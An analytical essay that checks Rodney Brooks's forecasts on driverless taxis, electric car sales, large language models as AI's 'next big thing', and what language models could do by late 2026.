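Stumpf put Waymo's ridership in October 2026 at more than half a million paid rides a week, a rate of about 26 million a year, compared with 4 million rides in 2024. Herger's much higher estimate of 4 million rides a month is extrapolated from a figure of 1.4 million a month for the San Francisco area. The roughly 1,200 cars there would each have to make nearly 40 trips a day to reach that figure, so Stumpf's lower number is easier to believe.

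Waymo is also opening new cities to the public more quickly. In Dallas, it began carrying people from a waiting list in February 2026 and, according to its *From the road* (2026), carried nearly 150,000 of them before it admitted everyone in August. In San Diego and Tampa, it took only six weeks, from the start of September to 14 October, to open the service to anyone with the app.

Waymo had 1,500 cars in May 2025 and about 4,000 in October 2026, so its fleet was doubling roughly every year. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that the company would use part of a $5 billion loan to reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. To do that, it would have to double its fleet about every six months. The plan would provide enough cars for 50 cities to have 400 each, so if Brooks's prediction holds, a shortage of cars need not be the reason.

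Brooks wrote in August 2026 that Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with the cars there. Waymo's whole US fleet is actually about that size, so his point is stronger than he realised. His 2018 table puts the number of cars in the US at about 260 million, or 65,000 for every Waymo. If the fleet keeps doubling every year, it will reach 1% of that total in about 2036. This comparison understates Waymo's importance, because a taxi carries many more people in a day than a private car. Still, it shows that very fast growth is consistent with Brooks's timescale of "decades".

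### Trouble on the freeways

Brooks argues that making a machine work at scale is far harder than making it work for the first few dozen customers. Waymo's freeway service supports his argument. In November 2025 the company began offering freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and later added Miami and Austin. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo stopped these rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update and resumed freeway rides in three areas at the end of July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

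The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides in all five areas and continued testing with staff behind the wheel.

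Dickmanns's van demonstrated motorway driving in 1987, but 39 years later the leading American company could not sell rides on motorways. An open motorway is fairly simple to drive on. Roadworks and police operations are rare on any one trip, but a fleet of thousands encounters them constantly, and a single situation the cars cannot handle can shut down the service.

Despite the trouble, Waymo kept expanding on ordinary streets. It started service in three cities in the month after the first pause ended. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

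### Zoox and Tesla

In his 2025 prediction about Waymo and Zoox, Brooks added that "No one else matters" to the success of self-driving cars in the United States. He reasoned that a newcomer would need enormous sums, which investors would not provide if the two leaders failed. All three companies that had carried passengers in cars with no human driver (Waymo, Zoox and Cruise) had a very rich owner.

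Brooks is clearly right about Waymo so far, but Zoox has done little to justify including it in the prediction. In January 2026 Zoox was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied for them. By July it covered more of San Francisco, but Brooks described it as "still not really available to the public".

Tesla has the money to compete, so Brooks needs other reasons to dismiss it. He pointed to its record in Austin, where it started a taxi service in 2025 with 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. Tesla had reported at least seven accidents by October. That month its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the Austin fleet would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, but in November he said it would only double. He had also wanted Tesla to be in six more cities by the end of the year, including Phoenix and Miami, but it reached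 none of them. In July 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis all still had a human driver inside or following in a second car. Stumpf wrote in October that Tesla wasn't close to Waymo's scale. The prediction runs until 2036, so Tesla has plenty of time to prove it wrong.

### Electric cars

Brooks predicted that cars running entirely on batteries would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. People on Twitter told him he was far too pessimistic. One reader of the 2018 post bet on 50% by 2030. In 2021 someone cited the prediction as proof that Brooks was a pessimist and so should not be trusted on self-driving cars.

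When Brooks answered that critic in January 2022, the latest annual share he had was 1.7%, for 2020. He worked out that it would have to double four times in seven years to get near 30%, and thought this possible but not much before 2027. At first the share grew fast enough. It was 5.3% by early 2022, and a year later he thought his date looked pessimistic. Then growth slowed, as the quarterly figures he collected show (in per cent of new car sales):

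| Year | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| 2023 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| 2024 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| 2025 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 10.5 | |

The jump to 10.5% came as buyers hurried to use a federal tax credit before it ended on 30 September 2025. The share for all of 2025 was below 8.5%. In July 2026 Brooks marked the prediction as right because manufacturers were cutting production, and sales would have had to more than triple at once for it to be wrong. He called his date "probably wildly optimistic".

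Brooks was right, but his rule does not explain why. Electric cars were his first example of an easy technology, and engineers built good ones in large numbers. The delay came from buyers, prices and politics. In Norway, which taxes petrol cars heavily, 89% of the cars sold in 2024 were fully electric. Brooks concluded that electrification is a choice each country makes. If so, the American figures reflect American policy more than how fast technology spreads.

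### What nobody tried to build

Several of Brooks's car predictions were correct because hardly anyone was working on what they described. He predicted that no freeway lane for driverless cars would open before 2021, and that no lane where cars communicate and drive close together at high speed would open before 2024. He also predicted that no profitable garage where cars park themselves would open before 2023. Such a garage could fit more cars because nobody would need room to open a door. He thought engineers could have built both the high-speed lane and the garage, and an American consortium had worked on automated highways in 1997. But car companies wanted vehicles that could drive anywhere and lost interest in special roads.

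Brooks was right to doubt, in January 2022, that he deserved credit for these predictions. A "no earlier than" (NET) date is supposed to reflect how hard something is, which can't be tested if no one tries to do it. The dates still count as correct under his rules.

The same thing happened with his prediction that a major city would close a district to human drivers, no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. In July 2026 he marked the first date as right because no city had even considered it, "except perhaps Singapore". He expects to miss the second date for the same reason, and he probably will, since he misjudged what cities would do.

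In 2018 Brooks expected cities to give driverless cars separate lanes and districts first, with marked stops for passengers. He rejected the popular view that they would replace ordinary cars one for one. Waymo instead put its cars in normal traffic and let passengers choose where to go. Brooks had predicted that a taxi service with free choice of destination would not arrive before 2032. That date was much too late, perhaps because he had put the service near the end of a series of changes to cities that turned out to be unnecessary.

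### The industry's forecasts from 2017

The forecasts that Brooks collected in March 2017 are his best evidence that other people expected too much too soon. By January 2026, he wrote, 18 of the 20 had reached their dates and none had come true, even late. In January 2022, however, he had listed 23 forecasts, 17 of them due, and he has not explained the difference. The three missing forecasts don't change the result, since he counts no successes in any year.

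Overconfidence about driverless cars began long before 2017. Brooks cited Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, which describes how General Motors promised driverless cars for 1960 at the 1939 World's Fair and promised them again in 1964. In April 2019 Musk said there would be a million autonomous Tesla taxis by the end of 2020. Brooks and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat all of them on the last day of that year, but there were none.

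Companies that publish such dates want to attract investors and customers, so their forecasts are not very difficult to beat. Brooks's verdict on them also depends partly on his strict meaning of "driverless". If services like Waymo's count, a 2017 forecast that driverless taxis would let passengers choose their destination in 2021 would have been about three years too early, while Brooks's was eight years too late. But most of the companies on his list were predicting their own products, which did not appear.

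### Falcon 9, chatbots and the limits of the theory

Brooks gave one of the best counterexamples to slow deployment, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. SpaceX had launched it 46 times by the end of 2017, over about eight years. By the end of 2025 the total was 582, with a single failed booster. Brooks calculated growth of 38% a year, which is growth in the running total, not in launches per year. He called this a very high rate for any complex technology and wrote that he "certainly did not foresee" it. None of his predictions was about Falcon 9, so his failure to foresee this growth did not make any of them wrong.

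The rocket fits his 2018 rule, which put reusable rockets among the easy technologies, but not his later claim that hardware takes more than 20 years to spread. SpaceX had an unusual advantage because about half the launches carried its own cargo, mostly satellites for its Starlink internet service, so it did not have to wait for customers to change their habits. The V-2 did not depend on customers either. Germany's wartime government decided to use it and fired 3,172 armed V-2s in about eight months.

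Chatbots are a harder case for Brooks. His estimate for software was 20 years or more, but ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and more than a billion people were using AI by late 2026. He does not discuss the number of users in his August post. One possible defence is that his explanation of why software spreads slowly was about businesses that would have to reorganise their work around it, while a person can ask a chatbot for a recipe without reorganising anything. That defence works for his fourth time scale, since a billion users do not prove that the economy has changed, but not for his third, which is about mass adoption.

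The theory's success seems to depend less on whether a technology is hardware or software than on how many people have to change something before it is useful. Falcon 9 is hardware and spread quickly, while IPv6 needed mostly new software and spread slowly. IPv6 brings little benefit until most of the network has switched, whereas a chatbot is useful to its first user, on a phone that person already owns.

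In 2018, a reader pointed out to Brooks that mobile phones had completely changed life in about 30 years, and asked why cars should be different. Brooks replied that phones could develop alongside what people already had, whereas driverless cars would need space in cities that somebody else would have to give up. This distinction is a better guide to how quickly a technology spreads than the difference between hardware and software. Brooks misapplied it to taxis, because Waymo's cars did not need streets of their own.

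Some of his remaining car predictions are therefore safer than others. He predicted that electric cars would not make up nearly all US sales before 2038, and that most American cities would not close most of their downtowns to human drivers before 2045. For either to happen sooner, millions of people or hundreds of city governments would have to change what they do. His prediction that driverless taxis would not serve every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts before 2035 is more at risk. Waymo could prove it wrong largely by itself, if regulators let it operate there and its cars can cope with snow.

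## Whether language models were the "next big thing" he predicted

Several predictions in Brooks's robotics and AI table are about what people would think of a technology, so nobody can score them by counting cities or cars. The boldest is the "Emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning." Brooks expected this no earlier than (NET) 2023 and by 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and that papers about it existed. He also expected many people to call something the next big thing before 2023, and all of them to be wrong.

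In January 2024 he marked the prediction as right and named large language models (LLMs) as the next big thing. The date and the general agreement about LLMs are easy to accept, but it is harder to accept that they are "beyond deep learning", because an LLM is itself a deep neural network.

### The exchange with Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, commented under the 2018 post that he agreed with almost all of it, but wanted Brooks to replace "deep learning" with "supervised learning" throughout. Supervised learning means training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. LeCun considered deep learning a much broader idea, in which engineers assemble blocks of calculation with adjustable numbers and then tune the numbers step by step to reduce the error. He wrote that this idea was "simply not going away", and compared it to the idea of a heat engine, which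 would have survived even if steam engines had disappeared in the early 20th century.

Brooks replied that he had meant that "the hype bubble around them will burst", not that the method would disappear. He said the techniques of the previous five years would remain useful, but within a few years there would be a new "poster child" for the power of AI and a new bubble "around something different". The sign he suggested was that applicants to the top graduate schools would mention the new thing more often than deep learning, which was then the most common phrase in their applications. This is a good test because the schools could count the mentions, but Brooks gave no count when he scored the prediction.

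### The search for a candidate

In January 2021 Brooks saw no real candidates for the next big thing. He thought it might be a technique that gave machines common sense or attention, meaning the ability to concentrate on what matters. He had watched his 18-month-old grandson try to open locked doors by experimenting with the lock and mostly ignoring the wood around it, whereas a learning program might treat the whole door alike. Brooks dismissed GPT-3, the LLM that OpenAI had released in 2020, as overhyped. A reader asked him in the comments to address how transformers, the networks behind LLMs, improve as they grow. If Brooks's later score is right, the reader had pointed to the next big thing two years early.

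By January 2022 Brooks had three candidates for the next big thing: transformers, foundation models (large networks trained once and then adapted to many uses) and unsupervised learning (which uses unlabelled data). He called all three "derivatives of deep learning" and wrote that if they were all he got, he would be "terribly disappointed, and probably have to give myself a bad grade". He accepted that LLMs had some importance, but less than people imagined. If foundation models turned out to be the next big thing, he would go back to being "a grumpy old man".

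A year later, about a month after ChatGPT's release, he leaned towards neuro-symbolic AI as the next big thing. This combines neural networks with an older approach, in which programs manipulate symbols that stand for things in the world. His evidence was that researchers across the field seemed interested and had started a journal, but he did not expect the approach to last. In the same post, he wrote that LLMs "may find a niche".

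Brooks also suggested that one could classify ChatGPT as neuro-symbolic because it has more machinery than a plain deep network. That would have given him an answer to the objection that LLMs are only deep learning. But he dropped the idea in January 2024, when he wrote that he had thought the next big thing would perhaps be neuro-symbolic AI, "but clearly it is LLMs".

### The case for his score

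Brooks gave three reasons for claiming victory:

- **The date.** LLMs were in the public mind by December 2022, but it was only by March 2023 that they had clearly become the next big thing.
- **The agreement.** Until 2023 he had never heard politicians around the world talk about AI.
- **The paper.** The 2017 paper on the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need*, was already out when he made his list.

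In January 2026, Brooks asked himself whether he had seen LLMs coming and answered "No and yes". He had expected something big around then, but had no idea what it would be. He admitted that he had been lucky with both the year and the paper. He attributed the rest to experience, since he had noticed what earlier big things in AI had in common and how long they took to arrive.

The date is the most impressive part of the prediction, although he would have been too pessimistic if the general agreement had come a few weeks sooner. He deserves much less credit for the part about the paper, because almost any success in AI has forerunners, and they are easy to find. In January 2021, for example, Brooks wrote that GPT-3 "was actually invented, using neural networks, back in 1956" and cited two papers from that year. He would probably have found a suitable paper whatever the next big thing had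 been.

Brooks has not scored his remark that everyone who claimed before 2023 to have identified the "next big thing" would be wrong. By his own account, people were already excited about transformers and foundation models in January 2022. If LLMs are the next big thing, the people who had called them that by then were right, and this part of his prediction was wrong.

Brooks's reply to LeCun is the best defence of the score. He treats a "next big thing" as a fashion, so the prediction comes true when people start talking mainly about something other than deep learning, which happened in 2023. He used the phrase the same way in January 2022, when he described the next big thing as the new "go to hot topic in AI" and wrote that neural networks had already been the next big thing three times. He probably had in mind the perceptron (an early neural network), backpropagation (the standard way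 to train a network) and deep learning, which he had listed together a year earlier. LLMs can arguably count as new in 2023 if deep learning could in 2012, since deep learning kept the same kind of artificial neuron and the same training method, and mainly added layers.

He also seems to have expected this fashion to end like the others. He closed the 2024 scorecard with a warning, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might be just around the corner. No such collapse had come by late 2026.

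### What "beyond deep learning" requires

Some readers disputed the score. In the Hacker News discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), the commenter sashank_1509 called the prediction "clearly false" because LLMs are deep learning.

Brooks's own descriptions support this objection. In January 2025 he explained that a transformer consists of many layers of simple artificial neurons, and that the details of the 2017 design are in how the layers are connected. The most important connections are the "attention" in the paper's title. They let the network calculate how much every other word in a passage should affect how it processes the current word. Engineers still train the whole network the way LeCun described, so it is deep learning in his sense. In LeCun's comparison, the transformer is like the diesel engine, a new design that is still a heat engine.

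The best objection, though, is Brooks's own remark about a bad grade, which he made about the same technology before he knew the outcome. ChatGPT is a transformer and a foundation model, and it was trained mostly on unlabelled text, so it combines all three candidates he had dismissed as derivatives. Between January 2022 and January 2024, LLMs became much better and far more widely used, but no less derivative. Brooks has not explained why better performance and wider use changed the grade.

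His reply to LeCun does not fully answer the objection either. He said that deep learning would stay in use, but also that the next bubble would be around "something different". The order of the 2018 table suggests the same. Just above the "next big thing", Brooks predicted that the popular press would report the end of the deep learning era and that investors would want more than deep learning, so a reader would have expected the next row to be about a different idea.

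Brooks originally predicted that people would agree on a next big thing between 2023 and 2027, and that it would go beyond deep learning. LLMs meet the first condition but not the second, so he was half right. In January 2026 he made the prediction sound more successful by leaving out deep learning and describing it as about "something new and big that everyone accepted".

Brooks was much stricter about Waymo than about LLMs. He refused to count Waymo's taxis against his 2032 date because they have remote helpers, but with LLMs he accepted the public's impression and overlooked how the technology works. Under the stricter standard, his "next big thing" prediction would still be open, and something truly different would have until the end of 2027 to appear.

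### Doubts about deep learning

The same table has five other predictions about opinion, all of which Brooks has scored.

| What Brooks predicted | Date | His mark | His evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics start to discuss the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | Right | Research papers |
| The technical press reports these limits, and those of programs that learn games by trial and reward | BY 2018 | Right | Press stories |
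| The popular press starts to run stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Right | An article in *The Economist* |
| Venture capitalists see that a start-up needs more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic | His impression that many had learned this sooner |
| The press and researchers outgrow the Turing test and Asimov's laws as measures of progress | NET 2022 | Right | Coverage of ChatGPT, and a story in *Nature* |

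The first prediction carried no risk, because its date had passed when Brooks published it on 1 January 2018, and he noted beside it that this was "already happening". The second was nearly as safe, since technical journalists were likely to report what researchers were saying.

The academic doubts were about real weaknesses, but a method can have such weaknesses and still improve enormously. In his January 2020 scorecard, Brooks had discussed deep learning's carbon footprint, how much faster people learn than it does, and the failure of game-playing programs to apply their skill elsewhere.

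The popular-press prediction was riskier, and Brooks judged it strictly at first. In January 2020 he did not count opinion pieces by outsiders; reporters themselves had to say that the era was over. He thought Axios and *Wired* were getting close.

A year later he was generous in accepting the article in *The Economist* as fulfilling his prediction. The headline was "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in", and the line below it said that many people felt AI had failed to deliver. Both lines were about disappointment with AI, and neither said that the era of deep learning was over. Brooks's comment in the table was also weaker than his prediction. He wrote that some outlets had "come to terms with DL having been oversold" while hype remained the main subject of AI stories.

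It was fair to say people had oversold deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton, another of its pioneers, said in 2016 that it would be better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. Brooks pointed out in 2025 that the world needed more radiologists than ever. But people can expect too much of a technology that is still far from its limits, as deep learning was in 2020.

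Brooks expected that 2020 would not stand out from the years around it in the history of AI. GPT-3, whose successors made ChatGPT possible, came out that year. The year also ended with AlphaFold, a deep-learning system from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Brooks called AlphaFold "a real push forward" on proteins but wrote that it did not advance AI or machine learning at all. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

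Three years after he agreed that the press had announced the end of an era, Brooks named another deep network as the next big thing in AI. His 2020 score was therefore a very poor guide to the technology, and at best reflected the mood of some journalists. A student who had avoided deep learning because of their articles would have made a bad mistake, although Brooks did not recommend that and had told LeCun that the techniques were here to stay.

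The venture capital prediction is the one he marked against himself, on equally thin evidence. In 2018 he warned that there would be "no way to know when things change exactly", and in 2021 he gave no figures to show that investors had changed. By January 2025 he was again complaining that hype distorted where they put their money, and that they preferred an untested idea with an enormous possible payoff to a sound business. If he was right, many of them had either not learned the lesson by 2021 or soon forgot it, and his cynicism in 2018 may have been more accurate than his apology.

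### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if a person who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human. Isaac Asimov's three laws, from his science fiction, require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. Brooks had long wanted people to stop using either as a measure of progress, and wrote "I wish, I really wish" beside the prediction.

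The objection to Turing's test is old. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of the field, wrote that a machine could in principle pass by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say to it, which few people would call thinking.

Brooks was right about the date, because he predicted only that the change would not come before 2022. In January 2022 he found that the serious technical press was questioning the test, but both the test and Asimov's laws still appeared in popular stories. He expected the change that year and wondered whether he was "guilty of confirmation bias". A year later he noted that the excited coverage of ChatGPT had not mentioned the test. In January 2024 he cited a story in *Nature* about the test's absence and declared that the change had happened. He did not mention Asimov's laws in either of these later comments, so he has shown only half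 of what he claimed.

Brooks wanted people to lose interest in the test because they realised that imitating human conversation is a poor measure of intelligence, but that was probably not why they did. In January 2023 he wrote that the performance of ChatGPT and similar systems "pushes way past the old comparisons". People may have lost interest mainly because machines had become so good at conversation that passing the test no longer seemed remarkable. If so, this prediction came true because of deep learning, whose decline Brooks had expected the press to be reporting by then.

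### A successor to the artificial neuron

Brooks predicted in 2025 that today's simple artificial neurons would have several possible successors by 2036, but no clear winner.

Brooks's argument starts with the age of the standard artificial neuron, which a diagram in a 1960 report by Bernard Widrow still describes. Neuroscientists have since learned a great deal about real neurons, but hardly any of it has affected the artificial ones. Researchers have mostly changed how the units are connected and trained. In 1979, for example, Kunihiko Fukushima described a network that could recognise a handwritten digit anywhere in an image without learning it separately in each position.

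Brooks thinks that money will now drive the search for alternatives. Training a new LLM can cost billions of dollars and uses huge amounts of electricity. The weights of the largest models take up more than a terabyte of memory, so these models cannot run on a phone or inside a robot. Companies would therefore gain enormously from better neurons or better ways of connecting or training them.

Companies have an incentive to look for a new kind of neuron, but engineers can save money more easily by training smaller models and storing each weight less precisely. A model with 3 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs about 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. As long as such savings continue, companies have less reason to take a risk on a new kind of neuron. This makes it more likely that Brooks will be right about 2036, though it weakens his reason for expecting a rush of alternatives.

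The history of the transformer is the best reason to doubt Brooks's prediction. The transformer went from a research paper to worldwide fame in less than six years, so a better neuron published in 2028 could be the clear winner by 2034. But the transformer kept the standard neuron, and its inventors could use existing chips and training methods. A new neuron would have to compete with systems that run on hardware designed for the old one, and ten years is a short time to do that. The prediction is also fairly safe because Brooks has not defined a "clear winner". In July 2026 he confirmed that he would discuss the prediction every January until 2037.

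This prediction makes his score for the "next big thing" harder to defend. If today's neurons have no clear successor by 2036, as he predicts, they will have none by 2027 either. Any next big thing that arrives by then would then almost certainly use the same neurons as deep learning, and in January 2022 he thought a mere derivative of deep learning would deserve a bad grade.

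## What he said language models could not do

Brooks named large language models (LLMs) as the next big thing in AI, but he has always doubted that they can do most of what people expect of them. He made nearly all his forecasts about their abilities outside his tables, in the surrounding text or in essays and interviews, and did not score them. This section lists the main ones, along with earlier forecasts about AI in general, with a verdict on each as of December 2026.

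| Date | What Brooks wrote | How it has turned out |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | AI is "less than 1% of the way there" (to human-level intelligence and physical ability) | Impossible to score |
| January 2018 | AI will consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come" | Wrong for work done on a computer |
| January 2021 | GPT-3's rants "will not let it be part of any serious product" | Wrong within six months |
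| January 2021 | AlphaFold may never revolutionise drug discovery | Undecided |
| January 2022 | AI is "probably a few hundred years away from where most people think it is" | Has no date, but looks far too pessimistic |
| January 2023 | The novelty of LLMs "will wear off" when people try to build large systems with them | Wrong |
| March 2023 | GPT models "cannot reason" | Wrong for the models of 2026 |
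| March 2023 | Any reliable application will have to be "super-boxed in" | Half right |
| January 2025 | AI is "not on the verge" of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists | Right so far |

The two broadest estimates are hardly forecasts. In 2018 Brooks added that nobody had any real idea how to get from 1% to 5%, but admitted that he had made up the percentages and might have inflated them tenfold. His 2022 remark was about the gap between AI's actual state and its reputation. He compared the field to chemistry before the discovery of oxygen, when chemists explained fire by an imaginary substance called phlogiston. If people in 2022 expected human-level AI within a few decades, he was implying that it would take until the 23rd century or later. Progress over the next four years makes that very hard to believe.

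### GPT-3 and AlphaFold

In January 2021 Brooks wrote a long attack on GPT-3 that he labelled a rant. He compared GPT-3 to a Ouija board, in which people see what they wish to see, and said it had only "words and their relationships with no model of the world". He was also angry at journalists, with good reason. *The Guardian* had GPT-3 produce eight texts of about 500 words each, edited them into one piece of about 1,100 words, and said that GPT-3 had written it.

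His forecast about products failed quickly. In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a programming assistant built on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. ChatGPT came from the same family of models a year and a half later. Companies were already building products on the original GPT-3 too, which counts against the forecast even if Brooks meant only that version.

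In *What Will Transformers Transform?* (March 2023), Brooks explained what he had missed. At a conference in August 2021, he heard Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, say that he regularly asked an early GPT model which software libraries to use for a project. The answers did not have to be fully accurate, because they only had to get Brockman started. Brooks called this a "revelation". His 2021 forecast had assumed that an unreliable system cannot be useful, but it can be when the user is able to recognise a bad answer.

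Brooks was more respectful of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. His main complaint was that it did very well on some proteins and very badly on others, and that nobody could tell which without already knowing the answer. DeepMind largely dealt with this by having AlphaFold give a confidence score for each part of a predicted shape. His view that AlphaFold did not advance AI was too strong, since its 2020 version used a new network design.

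He was more careful about drugs, writing that AlphaFold would probably not revolutionise drug discovery "without a lot more work on it, and perhaps never". A new drug usually takes more than ten years to develop, so it is too early to judge this forecast.

### Likely words and true answers

Brooks has given the same main argument against trusting LLMs since 2023, and stated it most fully in his January 2026 scorecard:

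1. A model learns only which words are likely to come next, and builds its answer from them.
2. The result is therefore something that *sounds like* an answer. It may be true, or it may be what he calls a confabulation (most people say "hallucination"), and the user cannot know in advance which it will be.
3. People therefore need other mechanisms around the model before they can rely on it.

Given a question *q*, a language model assigns an answer made of the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ the probability P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁). This formula has no term for whether the answer is true. Brooks made this point briefly in a 2023 interview, saying that what an answer should sound like "is different from what an answer should be" (quoted in Tangermann, *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize*).

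Brooks also has an explanation for why people trust LLMs too much. In a 2024 interview summarised by OODA Loop, he said that people who see an AI system do one task well assume it is competent at similar tasks, as a person would be. For example, someone who talks fluently about diseases usually knows some medicine. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), Brooks called this "the classic con", in which a fast talker seems to have more to offer than he does.

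ChatGPT's early failures included mistakes that no person who wrote such good English would make. In an example Brooks took from the economist Gary Smith, a user told ChatGPT that a table didn't fit in a car because it was too small, and asked what was too small. ChatGPT said the table was, and then agreed that a smaller car might help.

The weak point in the argument is the second step. If a text contains "347 × 29 =", the most likely continuation is 10,063, because people usually write down correct results. A model whose training data didn't include this calculation can predict the result reliably only if it has some way to calculate it. Predicting words well can therefore require more than information about which words go together. A reader made a similar point to Brooks in 2021, noting that GPT-3 could do arithmetic although nobody had trained it specifically for that.

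A commenter on Brooks's *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink* (December 2023) argued that LLMs probably just capture surface patterns in their training text, because they improve only with more data and more weights. But experiments on small models show that a model can also learn about the thing its training text describes. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. Othello is, however, much simpler than the real world.

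In January 2025 Brooks conceded that LLMs "miraculously" seem to infer some kind of representation partly independent of any particular human language, and that nobody really understands why they work so well. That concession is hard to reconcile with his claim that LLMs have only words and their relationships.

His argument also leaves out a later stage of training. Since about 2024, AI companies have used large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The model still produces one word at a time, but the likely words now lead to a correct result more often. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that more training "doesn't make things better necessarily", which was a poor prediction of the year that followed.

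### The Chinese Room

Brooks and others had argued that human language depends heavily on things outside language, so a program that knew only text could not consistently perform like a human speaker. In December 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT had left these arguments "challenged or broken", and that he did not yet know how to fix them.

The same essay discusses a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a set of rules. The answers look fluent, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program would not understand anything either.

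Brooks had given two replies to Searle in a 2002 book. One was that the whole system of person, rules and notes might understand Chinese even if the person does not, just as a brain understands it though no single neuron does. The other was that a person would need decades to follow so many rules. The room seems not to understand partly because it is so slow, so we can conclude little from it about a computer billions of times faster.

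ChatGPT now runs a program of that kind at the speed of conversation. Brooks admitted that, by his 2002 argument, he would have to say ChatGPT understands Chinese. He still denies that it does, because it has no grounding in physical reality, and he conceded that his old and present selves "are not being intellectually coherent".

This concession weakens his case more than he acknowledges. His claim about grounding used to imply a testable prediction, that a program without grounding could not converse like a person, and this turned out to be false. He now says that a machine cannot understand "in the same way we do", which may be true, but we cannot use it to predict what an LLM will fail to do.

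Brooks wrote that ChatGPT had proved followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky wrong in an older dispute at MIT. They had argued that statistical methods would never produce anything useful for language, because learning a grammar requires an inborn one. Brooks recalled shouting at them over this in hiring meetings.

### His compiler and the coding assistants

Brooks supports his argument with an example from his own programming. For more than 30 years he has maintained a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. The compiler writes these instructions into memory as data and then has to make them executable. His old method of doing this stopped working on Apple's M1 chips, which had stricter security, so in early 2023 he asked ChatGPT for help.

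He has told this story in two ways. In March 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT's explanation was perfect for the older Intel-type Macs, matching exactly what he had done for years, but completely wrong for an M1. In January 2026 he wrote that its instructions used library functions with plausible names that did not exist, and that when he asked for their documentation, its reply acknowledged this and included an apology.

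Both things may have happened, since he could have asked more than once. But the first account is much closer to the event. It describes a mistake that an experienced colleague with outdated knowledge could also make, so the invented functions fit his argument about plausible words better.

By 2026 Brooks was impressed by coding assistants, which he described as specialised LLMs. He wrote that they do not cause programmers the same grief, and that there had been "real progress" in a "high impact, but narrow use field". He called them a great example of what happens when companies constrain their models.

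This is partly right. A coding assistant can run the program it has written, read the error messages and try again, so it would find out by itself if it had used a function that doesn't exist. But the models inside these assistants also got much better, and they are mostly the same general models that answer questions about cooking or tax. Programming is not very narrow either, because people use software for almost everything they do with a computer.

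### What models could do in 2026

AI improved faster in 2026 than some close observers expected. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts that its author made in mid-January. One predicted the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need to do them. By early March, that forecast was clearly too conservative. A few months later, AI was proving dozens of obscure theorems, and the author also reconsidered a forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, although that case was less clear.

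These results refute the claim that GPT models cannot reason, unless "reason" means something other than working out a correct proof. They also refute his 2018 forecast of a "long, long time" of "point solutions" (systems built for one task), at least for work on a computer. That period lasted about five years, and a single family of general models now writes software, proves theorems and translates between languages.

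Brooks also predicted in March 2023 that successful uses of GPT models would always have a person "in the loop in some sense". The phrase "in some sense" makes this hard to disprove, because someone always sets the task or uses the result. In the same essay he wrote that any originality would have to come from "some other sort of engine" attached to the model. But the first proof of a theorem is original in at least one sense, and a proof-checking program attached to the model tests every step without suggesting ideas.

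His more cautious forecasts about jobs have held up. In January 2025 he said programmers and scientists would still have work, and they do. But his phrase "not on the verge" has no end date, so this forecast becomes less informative each year.

### Errors and checks

Brooks was right that LLMs confabulate and that people need to check what they produce. OpenAI warned in its own documents in 2023 that GPT-4 still tended to make up facts, often more convincingly than earlier models. Lawyers had to explain to courts why their briefs cited cases that did not exist. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus (2025) blamed generative AI's disappointing results on technology that had been unreliable from the start.

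People still need to check the work of better models. The software forecast that proved too conservative in 2026 was about tasks that AI completes only half the time, so someone has to find out whether each attempt worked.

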